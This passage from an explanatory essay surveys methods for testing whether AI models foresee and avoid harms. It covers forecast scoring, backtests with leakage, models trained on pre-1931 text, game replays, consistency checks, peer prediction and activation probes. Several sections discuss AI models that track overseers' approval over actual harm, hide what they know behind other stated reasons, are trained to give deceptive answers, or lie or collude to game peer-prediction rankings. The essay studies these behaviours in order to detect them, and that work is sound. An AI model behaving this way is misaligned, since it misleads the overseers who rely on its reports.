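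CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz

Here F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome will be at most z, and the bracket equals 1 if z is at least the actual outcome y and 0 otherwise. The formula adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold, so it penalizes large misses more than small ones.

In one experiment, Merrill and colleagues simulated 50 epidemics in which infections grew exponentially until a public health measure brought them down. They gave models the first 60 steps as unlabelled numbers and had them predict up to 210 steps ahead. More capable models tended to be less accurate, with a rank correlation of −0.62 between general capability and accuracy across 27 models. When the numbers grew in a straight line before a similar fall, the correlation was +0.61. The negative correlation therefore required accelerating growth as well as a sudden fall.

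Real data showed the same pattern. For US measles outbreaks between 1928 and 1962, more capable models predicted cases better two weeks ahead (+0.64) but worse 20 weeks ahead (−0.41). Merrill and colleagues also found the pattern in Covid-19 cases, US house prices before the crash and hyperinflation, but not in influenza, which grew less explosively.

The stronger models detect the exponential growth and extend it further, so their high estimates far exceed the actual outcomes. When Claude Opus 4.6 forecast Brazilian prices from 1985 to 1989, its response mentioned that a currency reform might stabilise them, but its median forecasts followed the trend and were about seven million times too high. Telling models what the data represented reversed the pattern for Covid-19 but made no difference for hyperinflation.

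These errors exaggerate harm. A model that tries to avoid harm and relies on such a forecast might accept a serious, certain harm to prevent a catastrophe that was never likely. Yes-or-no scoring can hide these errors completely. On one set of questions, capability correlated at −0.42 with accuracy measured by CRPS and at +0.45 with accuracy measured by the Brier score. The leading forecasting benchmarks use yes-or-no questions, so matching superforecasters on them does not show that a model can estimate the size of a harm. The previous section's comparison of forecasts with choices requires that estimate.

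### Backtests and leakage

Few developers can wait twelve years to learn whether a prediction was right. They can run a backtest instead, giving the model only information from before some past date, asking it to predict what happened next, and scoring the prediction immediately. The danger is leakage, in which information from after that date reaches the model and its knowledge is mistaken for foresight.

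*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes how a question can give away its own answer. If a time traveller from 2035 can already grade a prediction about whether people will find alien life before 2040, the answer must be yes, because a "no" could not be confirmed until 2040. In one published dataset, at least 10% of the questions were trivial for a similar reason. Harm backtests are especially prone to this, since a question about the long-run safety of an obscure chemical from 1930 suggests that something went wrong with it.

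Search engines also leak information about later events. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and restricted the results to pages from before December 2018, the city's Institute of Virology featured prominently, probably because the ranking reflected what people became interested in later. Testers also can't rely on a model's stated training cutoff. GPT-4o normally responded that it had no information about events after October 2023. Given a prompt that set its knowledge cutoff in November, it gave the correct date of a meeting between the US and Chinese presidents that month, though it might have guessed from earlier news.

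In *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026) measured how much leaked knowledge contributes to predictions. They split a model's written reasoning into separate claims, checked when each became public, and weighted each claim by how far it moved the prediction. On 1,942 questions whose answers predated the models' cutoffs, leaked claims made up between 1.0% and 5.2% of the weight, even though the models were instructed to ignore later information. Adding a date-filtered search raised this to between 4.7% and 13.1%.

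On 827 questions whose outcomes were too recent to be in the models' training data, leaked claims still carried 17% to 19% of the weight when models used search. On the older questions, a second check that removed late claims reduced that share to below 2% and lowered accuracy by at most 1.5 percentage points. This method only examines what the model writes, so it would miss a model that had learned the outcome in training but gave other reasons for its answer.

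The safest questions are those whose answers appeared after the model's release. But developers now train on data from closer and closer to the release date, so almost no past events remain on which they can test a new model cleanly. Harms offer even fewer usable cases, because the harm must have come to light only after training ended, which rules out nearly everything that takes years to appear. Developers who want results before release would have at most a few months of outcomes.

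### Models trained only on old text

Developers could avoid the shrinking window if a modern model could forget what it knows, but *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) notes that instructing a model to forget does not work reliably. Some researchers instead train models from scratch on old documents.

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe training a 13-billion-parameter model on English text published before 1931. They measured the probability the model assigned to each of nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. The probabilities were lower for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s.

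People can ask talkie for predictions in ordinary language. In The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, talkie predicts that a second world war is unlikely because the madness of 1914–1918 has passed. Its answer also mentions lingering hostility in Europe as a danger and China and Japan as a possible flashpoint. To score an answer like this, a tester would have to ask for a probability.

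In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) built a smaller model, TypewriterLM, from text published between 1700 and 1913. To look for leakage, they asked several historical models about 1,744 events and had a modern model mark the answers. Answers from the conversational version of talkie showed real knowledge of 53.3% of events before its cutoff and 0.9% of those after it. For one version of TypewriterLM, the figures were 20.3% and 0.6%. The models' poor recall partly explains these low leakage rates, because a model that recalls only a fifth of what it was supposed to learn would also fail to recall most of what leaked in.

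Even a small leak of later text into the training data could spoil a harm backtest. Luo and colleagues traced what TypewriterLM had learned about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 to a series that began before 1913 and continued long afterwards, but which the library had filed under its starting date. A chemistry journal filed the same way could contain the discovery that the test depends on. The earlier, smaller version of talkie had clearly learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, and the current one has also learned some details of the Second World War and its aftermath.

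Later values can leak into a model as well as later facts, and leaked values matter more when testing harm avoidance than when testing forecasts. Levine and colleagues taught talkie to converse partly by having Claude Sonnet 4.6 rate its replies. If talkie hesitates over a dangerous product, it may have learned that caution from a modern assistant. Luo and colleagues restricted their model's training replies to words from pre-1913 sources, but they say later social values are hard to detect.

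These models are also weak. On an easy test of school science, talkie scores 55.8%, while the modern Qwen3-4B, with less than a third as many parameters, scores 77.4%. If talkie failed to foresee a harm, a stronger model might still have foreseen it from the same books.

### Replaying a simulated world

History happens only once, so even a perfect backtest cannot show what would have followed from a different choice, but a computer game can be replayed to find out. Freeciv is a free strategy game in which players build cities, trade and fight over many simulated centuries. Merrill and colleagues had AI players compete against each other, paused each game at some point, and converted its state into a written report. Other models read the report and forecast quantities such as population and treasury. Each game is new, so these models cannot have read how it ended.

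According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute is also using Freeciv to compare ordinary, conditional and causal forecasts. Researchers can load a saved game, change only one thing, and replay both versions many times to measure how much the change affected the outcome. Alexander gives no results.

The same method could produce labels for harm. Suppose experimenters copy a game at turn 60 and change one city's water supply in the copy. They play each version 200 times and find that the city averages 8% fewer people by turn 180 with the original supply. They can then label that supply harmful without asking anyone's opinion. To create a foresight gap, they could secretly add a rule that makes the supply dangerous after 50 turns and leave evidence of the rule in records that the agent can analyse but its overseers cannot.

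Replayable worlds are better for testing whether a model can predict the effects of its actions than for testing whether it cares about them, because no real people get hurt. A model that knows it is playing a game might sacrifice simulated citizens to win, yet protect real people. It might also protect the simulated citizens only because it was instructed to count their welfare. The harms are also limited to those that somebody has programmed, so they can't include effects that depend on physics or biology unknown to people.

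### A backtest for harm

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are a good historical case. Manufacturers introduced these refrigerants around 1930 as a safe replacement for gases that were poisonous or flammable, and an expert at the time would have labelled them safe. In 1974, chemists linked them to the loss of upper-atmosphere ozone, which protects people from ultraviolet light. CFCs are so stable that they drift up intact, and sunlight then breaks them apart and releases chlorine, which destroys ozone.

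A tester could give a model trained on text up to 1930 a plain description of a CFC and ask what would happen if factories released a million tonnes of it. In a separate conversation, the tester would ask the model to choose between the CFC and a slightly more expensive refrigerant that is equally safe to breathe but breaks down within days in open air. This second refrigerant, which can be fictional, is needed because the real alternatives of the time sometimes poisoned people, so a model could reasonably have preferred CFCs to them even if it foresaw some ozone loss.

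The test also needs matched products that turned out to be harmless. Argon, which manufacturers put in light bulbs, is as stable as a CFC but does not damage ozone. If the model rejects argon too, it may simply be rejecting new uses of gases, or anything that stays in the air for a long time. The product descriptions should be equally long and favourable, and none should hint at why the tester chose the product.

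One refrigerant is very little evidence, so suppose the tester finds 20 products with harms discovered later and 20 harmless ones. The model avoids 12 of the harmful products and 4 of the harmless ones. A model that avoided 16 products but treated both groups alike would avoid at least 12 harmful ones only about 1% of the time. A model that follows the opinions of experts in 1930 should treat both groups alike, because those experts considered all 40 products safe.

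Finding 20 suitable products for one cutoff date would be hard, but testers could combine results from models with different cutoffs. Luo and colleagues mention one family of historical models with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946.

If the model accepts the CFC, the tester doesn't yet know whether it failed to foresee the ozone loss or ignored it. To find out, the tester repeats the choice and supplies the forecast, saying that the gas will thin the ozone layer and cause many cases of skin cancer. The results then have different explanations:

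| Choice without the forecast | Choice with the forecast | Harmless products | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids the CFC | Avoids it | Accepts them | It foresaw some harm and acted on it |
| Accepts the CFC | Avoids it | Accepts them | It would avoid the harm but didn't foresee it |
| Accepts the CFC | Accepts it | Accepts them | It does not act on this harm, even when told |
| Avoids the CFC | Avoids it | Avoids them | It is cautious about all new products |

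The model in the second row may be averse to harm but bad at chemistry, or it may track approval, since it could infer from the forecast what the tester wants. Another version of the test can help separate these explanations. The prompt gives the same forecast, with enough chemistry to make it convincing, and adds that the officials who will judge the choice have read the forecast, dismissed it and want the cheaper gas. A model that tracks approval should now choose the CFC, while a harm-averse one should still avoid it.

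If, to use invented figures, the harm-averse model would avoid the CFC 80% of the time in this version and the approval-tracking model 10% of the time, each refusal has a likelihood ratio of 8 in favour of harm-aversion. A harm-averse model might reasonably take the officials' dismissal as evidence that the forecast is wrong, so the tester should ask the model afterwards how likely it thinks the ozone loss is. A modern model can also take this version, because the tester supplies the foresight and the model doesn't have to be ignorant of the outcome. The case should be fictional, though, because a modern model would recognise CFCs and know that the officials were wrong.

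None of the studies of historical models described above ran such a test. Yakura and colleagues had talkie rate morally contested situations as good, bad or neither, so testers can ask it for judgements as well as predictions. But they were studying how conversations with talkie changed 240 people's views of the past, and did not compare its ratings with harms discovered later.

### Predicting changes in moral judgement

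People in 1930 did not know what harm CFCs would do. In other cases, such as slavery, people knew the consequences but only later came to see them as unacceptable. Some researchers have tried to use those later judgements as labels too.

An early attempt came from Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProgressGym*. They collected texts from the 13th to the 21st century and fine-tuned two models for each century, to stand in for the people of that time. A questionnaire with 5,104 items converted each model's answers into a list of 19 numbers that describe its values. In one task, PG-Predict, an alignment method receives the preferences of successive centuries and has to produce a model whose values resemble those of later ones. The score is

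U = Σₙ Σₘ max_{k ≥ m} ⟨φ(ŝₖ), φ(θₙ)⟩

Here φ(θₙ) is the list of values for the model that the method produces at step n, φ(ŝₖ) is the list for century k, and the angle brackets measure how similar they are. For each starting century m, the formula takes the best match from m onwards. A match with a late century counts for more because it is included for more starting centuries.

The formula therefore treats later values as better. That is plausible for the abolition of slavery, but not for every change in opinion. The historical models were also built from versions of Llama 3, which had already been trained on modern text, so the "13th-century" model may reflect many moral views from later centuries.

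Later work uses surveys, which record what people said at the time. In *Can Language Models Forecast Human Value Evolution?*, Ghenis (2026) gave language models past results from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans, and asked them to predict later ones. The share who said same-sex relations were not wrong had risen from 11% in 1973 to 62% in 2021. GPT-4o predicted 69% for 2024, but the actual figure was 55%. The survey had moved mostly online in the meantime, so part of the fall may come from a change in how people answer. *Beyond Static Snapshots* (2026) also models how the values of separate social groups in the World Values Survey change.

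The 2024 reversal shows why later opinion makes a poor answer key. The same model would score differently against opinion in 2021 than against opinion in 2024, although the morality of same-sex relations had not changed. Even an accurate survey of what people think doesn't show whether they are right.

Forecasts of opinion can help test what a model responds to. If a model predicts that people will condemn a practice in fifty years, a tester can check whether the model avoids the practice now, while its overseers still approve of it. A model that does so is not tracking its present overseers' approval, though it might still be tracking the approval of future overseers.

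### Where outcomes give no label

Scientists discovered the effect of CFCs 44 years after the chemicals were introduced. Developers replace their models far sooner than that, so by the time a slow harm can be labeled, the model that was tested is usually no longer in use. A good result for an old model is only indirect evidence about a new one. Early signs, such as a change in blood tests before an illness, can help if people know what to measure, but for an unforeseen harm people usually don't know. In the meantime, testers can at least check whether a model's forecasts contradict one another.

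If the agent chooses treatment B, nobody in the town will fall ill from treatment A, so the records can't show that the choice prevented anything. Incident records have the same gap because they list harms that happened. A warning that people act on also makes the forecaster look wrong. If the agent gives a 90% chance of widespread illness from treatment A and the engineers switch to B because of it, the illness never comes and the forecast gets a Brier score of 0.81. Similarly, a forecaster who predicted severe ozone loss by 2050 if CFC production continued should not lose marks, because countries agreed in 1987 to phase out CFCs.

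The engineers can avoid that penalty by making the forecast conditional on the town using A and cancelling the question if it doesn't. But then they have no score for the cases in which the agent's advice mattered most. They can score those cases only with data from towns that did use A. If some similar towns used it for unrelated reasons, such as a contract with a local supplier, their health records show roughly the harm the agent's advice avoided. Assigning the treatments to towns at random would give a cleaner comparison, but it would be unethical once the engineers had good reason to believe that A caused serious illness.

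However long testers wait, they can't label harms that people never recognise. They may also label a product harmless only because nobody has traced its effects, and a model that avoided it for good reason would lose marks and appear overcautious. Every harm in a backtest is one that people eventually recognised, so a model that predicts and avoids whatever people will one day condemn would get full marks. That model would protect the town from the illness but would have no reason to avoid the paperclip advertisement.

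## Checks that need no correct answer

The town's engineers may have to wait twelve years for health records, but they can look for contradictions in the agent's forecasts today. Suppose the agent gives a 60% chance that more than 1% of residents will fall ill under treatment A and, when asked separately, a 50% chance that 1% or fewer will. Exactly one of these must happen, so the probabilities should add up to 100%, but they add up to 110%. The engineers can tell that at least one is wrong without knowing any chemistry.

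Software testers use metamorphic testing for programs whose correct output they don't know. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) describes it as changing the input in a known way and checking that the output changes as it should. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) applies this method to models that may be better than any available judge. Each check uses questions whose relation people can verify, such as one being the opposite of the other. That relation implies a relation between the correct answers, even if nobody knows what they are. If the model's answers break it, at least one of them is wrong, though the check doesn't show which.

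### A superhuman chess program

Fluri and colleagues tried this on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that plays chess at a superhuman level. It rates each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). People don't know the correct rating of a difficult position, but even a beginner knows that some pairs of positions must have the same rating. For example, if there are no pawns and nobody can castle, rotating the board shouldn't change the rating.

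The researchers rotated and mirrored 200,000 random positions of this kind. The rating changed by more than 0.05 in 19.1% of them and by more than 0.5 in 0.08%. In one case, a rotation raised White's estimated chance of winning from 1% to 71%. In a position from a master-level game, Black's estimated chance fell from 68% to 0% after the move Leela had recommended.

Failures were much rarer on 400,000 positions from real games. Swapping the two sides changed the rating by more than 0.05 in only 0.4% of cases. But on positions without pawns, an algorithm that searched for contradictions found up to 40 times as many as random sampling did. Testers who find no contradictions may therefore have chosen the wrong inputs.

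### Finding a contradiction in a forecast

For forecasts, Fluri and colleagues used four rules. Rewording a question should not change the answer. The other three are:

- **Negation:** Pr(A) + Pr(not A) = 1. Some probes of model internals also rely on this rule.
- **Monotonicity:** some quantities can move in only one direction. The number of residents who have ever fallen ill cannot go down from one year to the next.
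- **Conditional probability:** Pr(A | B) × Pr(B) = Pr(B | A) × Pr(A), where Pr(A | B) is the probability of A if B is true. Both sides equal the probability that A and B are both true.

Let A be "a harmful by-product forms in the pipes" and B be "more than 1% of residents fall ill". Suppose the agent gives the by-product a probability of 0.4, and illness a probability of 0.5 if the by-product forms. The chance of both is then 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. In other conversations, it gives illness an overall probability of 0.1, and the by-product a probability of 0.6 if people fall ill. That makes the chance of both 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. Fluri and colleagues measure this kind of violation by the square root of the gap:

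√|0.06 − 0.20| = √0.14 ≈ 0.37

The researchers count any violation above 0.2 as strong. GPT-4 had strong violations in 10.9% of negation tests, 12.5% of rewording tests, 16.0% of monotonicity tests and 58.8% of conditional probability tests. The last figure is so high partly because of the square root, which turns a gap of 0.04 into a violation of 0.2. Random variation doesn't explain most of the failures. Repeating exactly the same question produced less than a fifth as many strong violations as rewording it.

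### Consistent forecasts can still be wrong

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) compared how well models followed ten such rules with how accurate their forecasts were. The more a model broke the conditional probability rule, the worse its Brier score tended to be, with a correlation of 0.92 on one set of questions and 0.71 on another. Violations of the negation rule predicted Brier scores much less well, with correlations of 0.60 and −0.36. Part of the relationship may exist only because better models are both more consistent and more accurate. The town's agent broke the negation rule with its 60% and 50%. OpenAI's o1-mini, which reasons before it answers, broke the rule at least that badly in more than half of the tests.

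The conditional probability rule could therefore give the engineers an early indication of how good the agent's twelve-year forecasts are. However, consistent forecasts can still be inaccurate. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes the negation and rewording checks. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to remove contradictions, its accuracy did not reliably improve.

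Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, found much the same with GPT-5.1 and web search. They tried moving its forecasts to the nearest consistent set, and having a language model with no special training reconcile them. Both methods removed every violation, but the first improved the Brier score by only 2.8% and the second made it 4.0% worse. Training a small model to reconcile related forecasts after reading the reasoning behind each one improved the score by 9.3%. Without the reasoning, the improvement fell to 2.7%, so most of the gain came from the information in the reasoning.

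### Testing whether aversion is stable

The engineers can also check choices for consistency. If the agent predicts the same harm from two versions of a decision, it should choose the same way in both. The versions could differ in their wording, in how the harm comes about, or in the field the decision belongs to. Researchers have run many tests of wording, but the other two kinds of test are only proposals.

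*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) reports a test in which four models judged 2,939 everyday disputes from a Reddit forum. Small edits, such as a change in the weather, altered 7.5% of the verdicts. That is hardly more than random variation, since the models gave different verdicts on identical text 4% to 13% of the time. Retelling the dispute from another point of view altered 24.3%. Engineers who run a rewording test should therefore also repeat the original wording several times, to see how much the choice varies when the text stays the same.

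*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) includes a scenario closer to the town's problem. An agent monitoring an industrial site detects a chemical leak. Its instructions are to wait for legal review, but the evidence suggests it must act immediately. Libert and colleagues wrote five versions of the scenario at each of five levels of harm, from a contained breach to a spill that poisons a wildlife reserve and a nearby school. They ran each combination 100 times. At a given level of harm, the wording should make no difference. As the harm increases, the share of runs in which the agent intervenes should move in only one direction.

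They tested nine frontier models on this scenario and two others, one about a sale to a confused elderly customer and one about a question on a bank's data policy. No model behaved coherently in all three. Rewording alone caused shifts of up to 99 percentage points in how often a model acted, and success in one scenario did not predict success in another. Rewording does not always have such a large effect. In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025), rewording two social-dilemma games changed the morality scores of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 by an average of only 1.8 points.

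A choice can also be too stable, so the engineers should include small edits that do change the harm. People consider it much less moral to campaign for the release of rightfully convicted prisoners than of wrongfully convicted ones. According to *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), language models largely rated the two campaigns as equally moral. Fluri and colleagues ran a similar test on bail decisions by making suspects' criminal records worse. In about 5% of cases, GPT-3.5-turbo refused bail to the original suspect but granted it to the same suspect with a worse record.

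Another variation is to state the consequences in the prompt. A harm-averse agent that has already predicted them should make the same choice when it reads them. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), models made the same decision with and without stated consequences in 73% to 97% of dilemmas, depending on the model. But a model that ignored consequences would also make the same choice both times, so high agreement is not evidence of foresight.

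Training a model to pass such checks may not improve its judgement. The training in *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) made a model's moral verdicts more stable when the order of presentation changed. The model still sided with whoever was telling the story in 44.0% of cases, down from 45.3%, and it accepted the user's framing slightly more often than before.

To test whether the route to harm affects the agent's judgment, the engineers could describe two water treatments from which it predicts equally many illnesses of equal severity. One corrodes the pipes and releases lead, a route the engineers understand. The other forms a by-product that builds up in garden soil and reaches people years later through vegetables. The agent might reasonably give less weight to a later illness if doctors could find a cure in the meantime, so the engineers should ask it to include that possibility in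 its forecast.

Evaluators could pair the case involving lead with a new coating for food packaging whose long-term effects toxicologists can't yet foresee. If the agent predicts eight illnesses per hundred people in both cases but avoids only the lead, it may be responding to human approval rather than to harm. Like the comparison of slopes, this test requires honest forecasts, but it doesn't need a formula for how choices depend on harm.

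*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes a more general test of whether a model's choices are consistent with each other. The tester offers the model many combinations of bets at different prices. A theorem from economics gives the exact condition under which the model's choices could all come from one set of beliefs and one set of preferences. Andrews found no published test of this kind on language models. The test applies only to sums of money, so the engineers could not use it directly for illness.

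### Ranking experts by how well they predict each other

Consistency checks test one model's answers for faults. With several models or people, a layperson can also use peer prediction, which ranks experts by how well they predict each other's answers. Qiu, Carroll and Allen explain peer prediction with a puzzle in their slides for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. The puzzle is how many full turns a circle of radius 1 makes when it rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3. The correct answer is 4, because travelling around the large circle adds a turn, but the tempting answer is 3, the ratio of the radii.

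Alice and Bob first write down their own answers in private. Each then predicts what the other wrote.

| | Own answer | Prediction of the other's answer | Correct prediction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 4 | 3 | Yes |
| Bob | 3 | 3 | No |

Alice ranks above Bob if she predicts his answer and he fails to predict hers. A layperson can rank them by comparing the two columns, without knowing that 4 is correct. The method works because someone who sees the extra turn can usually see why others would miss it, and someone who misses it can't predict the better answer.

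In the town example, suppose the agent reports that A is worse and correctly predicts that the engineers will say "equally safe", while the engineers wrongly predict that the agent will agree with them. The rule then ranks the agent higher. If the agent also answers "equally safe", both sides predict correctly and the rule ranks neither above the other.

But an agent could also reach the top by lying. It could give a random answer, which nobody would predict, and still predict the engineers correctly. To prevent this, Qiu and colleagues add a third participant, Carol, who predicts Bob's answer before and after she reads Alice's. Alice's reward is

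log Pr(Bob's answer | Alice's answer) − log Pr(Bob's answer)

If Alice's report raises Carol's probability for Bob's answer from 0.3 to 0.6, Alice earns log 2, or about 0.69. A random report gives Carol no information, so Alice earns nothing for it. Carol's reward depends on how accurately she predicts. If all participants start from the same beliefs, none can gain by lying while the others are honest.

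The accompanying paper, *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), tests this on exam questions. Qiu and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters to give deceptive answers, then retrained it to prefer answers that scored well on peer prediction. This restored most of the lost accuracy, although the model in Carol's role had only 135 million parameters. Small models that judged answers directly did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size.

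Many models know something about exam questions, but only one may foresee a particular harm. According to the slides, if only Alice has a piece of information, reporting it doesn't help Carol predict Bob's answer, so Alice has no incentive to reveal it. The town's agent would likewise have no incentive to report an illness that it alone foresees. Qiu and colleagues suggest using a large and diverse group, so that no participant can be sure of being the only one who knows. They describe this as more of a heuristic than a robust solution, and the same applies to their defence against participants who collude.

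### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Agreement between imperfect judges can also put limits on how accurate they are. Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, use two such limits to show that a model is better than the average person who labels the data. The first is

average human accuracy ≤ √(average agreement between two people)

If many annotators agree with each other 64% of the time, their average accuracy is at most √0.64, or 80%. This holds if one annotator being right doesn't make another less likely to be right. The model's accuracy is at least as high as its agreement with the annotators' combined label. If the model matches the majority label on 85% of questions, it is right on at least 85%, so it outperforms the average annotator. With 1,000 questions, confidence in that conclusion would be about 70%, and with 5,000 it would be over 99%.

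The second limit requires a separate assumption, that when the combined label is wrong, the model is more likely to give the correct answer than any particular wrong one. When harms are hidden, an approval-tracking model is instead more likely to repeat the wrong label. If the engineers wrongly label a thousand pairs of treatments "equally safe" and the model copies them every time, the formula gives it an accuracy of 100%. To justify the assumption, the engineers would already have to know that the model does not share their mistakes.

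*Poor-Supervised Evaluation for SuperLLM via Mutual Consistency* (Yuan, Feng and colleagues, 2024) replaces human labels with other models' answers. It proves that, given unlimited questions, a more accurate model agrees more often with a reference model, provided that the reference is more accurate than guessing and its predictions are independent of those of the models being tested. The better model agrees with the reference more often on questions the reference gets right, while independence makes the better and worse models agree with it equally often on questions it gets wrong, so those questions don't affect the ranking.

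Models from the same family, such as Llama 2, agreed with each other more than their accuracy would explain. The researchers' method gives weak reference models less weight or removes them. Its scores for 16 models had an average correlation of 0.977 with scores based on the correct answers.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Models trained on similar data tend to make similar errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a usual range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people, according to the paper. Some correlation is unavoidable, since a surprising event makes all sensible forecasters wrong in the same direction. Still, if the three models' errors are equally large, averaging their forecasts reduces error only about as much as averaging 1.2 independent forecasts, because 3/(1 +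 2 × 0.77) ≈ 1.2.

Voting among models doesn't solve the problem either. On a test of Colombian law in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the correct answer, but the majority often chose a different one.

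*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models make more of the same errors when they share a developer or architecture, and when they are individually more accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* also finds that mistakes become more similar as capability rises. So if ten advanced agents all tell the town that A and B are equally safe, the engineers should count their agreement as little more than one opinion.

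### How much a pass or a failure tells the engineers

An agent that forecasts only the harms the engineers could foresee would pass every consistency check. However they word the question, it rates A and B equally safe and picks the cheaper one, so its probabilities add up and its choices never change. The field test can't catch it either, because it never reports a hidden harm for the engineers to match with a familiar one. Andrews points out that a model can satisfy every axiom of rational choice and still have terrible preferences.

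The invented figures below show how often three kinds of model might pass a set of logic and rewording checks:

| Model | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| Harm-averse | 90% | 10% |
| Approval-tracking | 90% | 10% |
| Surface-matching | 30% | 70% |

A pass favours harm-aversion over surface-matching by a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.3, or 3 to 1, and a failure favours surface-matching by 0.7/0.1, or 7 to 1. Neither result helps distinguish harm-aversion from approval-tracking, because the likelihood ratio between them is 1. If the engineers start by considering all three equally likely, a pass raises the probability of harm-aversion from 33% to 43%, and a failure lowers it to 11%. Further passes can never raise it above 50%, because approval-tracking remains just as likely.

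A failure is also useful whatever its cause. Even if a harm-averse agent fails because it is careless, the engineers learn that its choice can depend on how they phrase the question.

The field test can distinguish harm-aversion from approval-tracking if the agent's forecasts are honest. Suppose a harm-averse agent avoids the harm 90% of the time in both the familiar and unfamiliar versions, while an approval-tracking agent avoids it 90% of the time in the familiar version and 50% in the unfamiliar one. The harm-averse agent then makes matching choices in 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of pairs, and the approval-tracking agent in 50%. A match favours harm-aversion by a likelihood ratio of 0.82/0.50 = 1.64, while a mismatch is stronger evidence, favouring approval-tracking by 0.50/0.18 ≈ 2.8. An agent that ignores harm and always picks the cheaper option would match every time, so the engineers should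 count only the pairs in which the agent avoids the familiar harm.

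## Reading predictions of harm from inside the model

Consistency checks use only the agent's answers and choices. The town's engineers can also examine its activations, the numbers a neural network computes between its input and its output. If the agent has worked out that treatment A will make people ill, its activations must contain that prediction in some form, even if it then writes that both treatments are safe. The impossibility theorems don't rule out this approach, because they concern behaviour.

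Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, prove a theorem that suggests where in a model to look for predictions of harm. A language model's last step converts its final layer of activations into a score for every possible next word. If two models give identical scores on every input in some set, then under mild conditions a single linear formula converts one model's final-layer activations into the other's. Any linear classifier that works on one model therefore has an exact counterpart for the other, so the final layer can't distinguish models whose scores match completely. Two agents that both pick B may still score the alternatives quite differently, in which case the theorem doesn't apply to them. It also doesn't cover earlier layers, where one agent might represent the illness and the other only the engineers' opinion.

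### Training a probe

The usual tool is a linear probe. It takes the activations at one layer, a list of numbers h, and turns them into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here w contains one weight for each number in h, w·h is the weighted sum, and b is a constant. The engineers might have the agent read reports on treatments whose effects doctors have already measured, each followed by the statement "This treatment will make residents ill." They record h after the last word and, without changing the agent, adjust w and b until p is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and p rises as h moves along it. If the probe gives 0.95 for treatment A and 0.05 for B, the agent has probably predicted that A will cause the illness.

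Researchers keep probes simple because a more powerful classifier could work out the illness from the agent's representation of the chemistry, and the engineers would then credit the agent with a prediction that the classifier had made. But simple probes can miss information in the activations. In one of Lee and Kondor's experiments, probes that could also multiply activations together scored 16.8 to 20.0 percentage points higher in AUROC, the ranking measure from the tampering tests, than linear probes. A linear probe may therefore find no prediction of illness even when the agent has made one.

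Training on these labels may find a direction that represents whether a treatment causes illness, or one that represents whether the engineers would expect it to, because both fit the labels for well-studied treatments.

### Searching for truth without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues tried to do without labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), a year before the weak-to-strong experiments. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), applies the negation rule from the consistency checks to a model's activations.

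The engineers would take a question such as "Will treatment A make more residents ill than treatment B?" and write it twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". The agent reads both versions and the engineers record its activations. The two versions differ in their last word as well as in their truth. To remove the first difference, the engineers subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No". They then train a probe to minimise the average over many questions of

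L = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min{p(yes), p(no)}²

where p(yes) and p(no) are the probabilities the probe gives to the two versions. The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. The second penalises indecision, since a probe that always gave 0.5 would otherwise have a perfect score. For a single question, the loss might work out as follows:

| p(yes) | p(no) | First term | Second term | Loss |
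|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

The first and last rows have the same loss but give opposite answers. The search can therefore find a direction that separates true statements from false ones without identifying which side is true. Burns and colleagues reported the more accurate of the two readings, which requires some labels to pick out, but they also describe a way to determine the correct reading in principle by combining statements.

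Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers (adjusted for any bias towards one answer) and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. More encouragingly, CCS stayed accurate when a model's own answers got worse. Starting the prompt with a series of wrongly answered questions reduced the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

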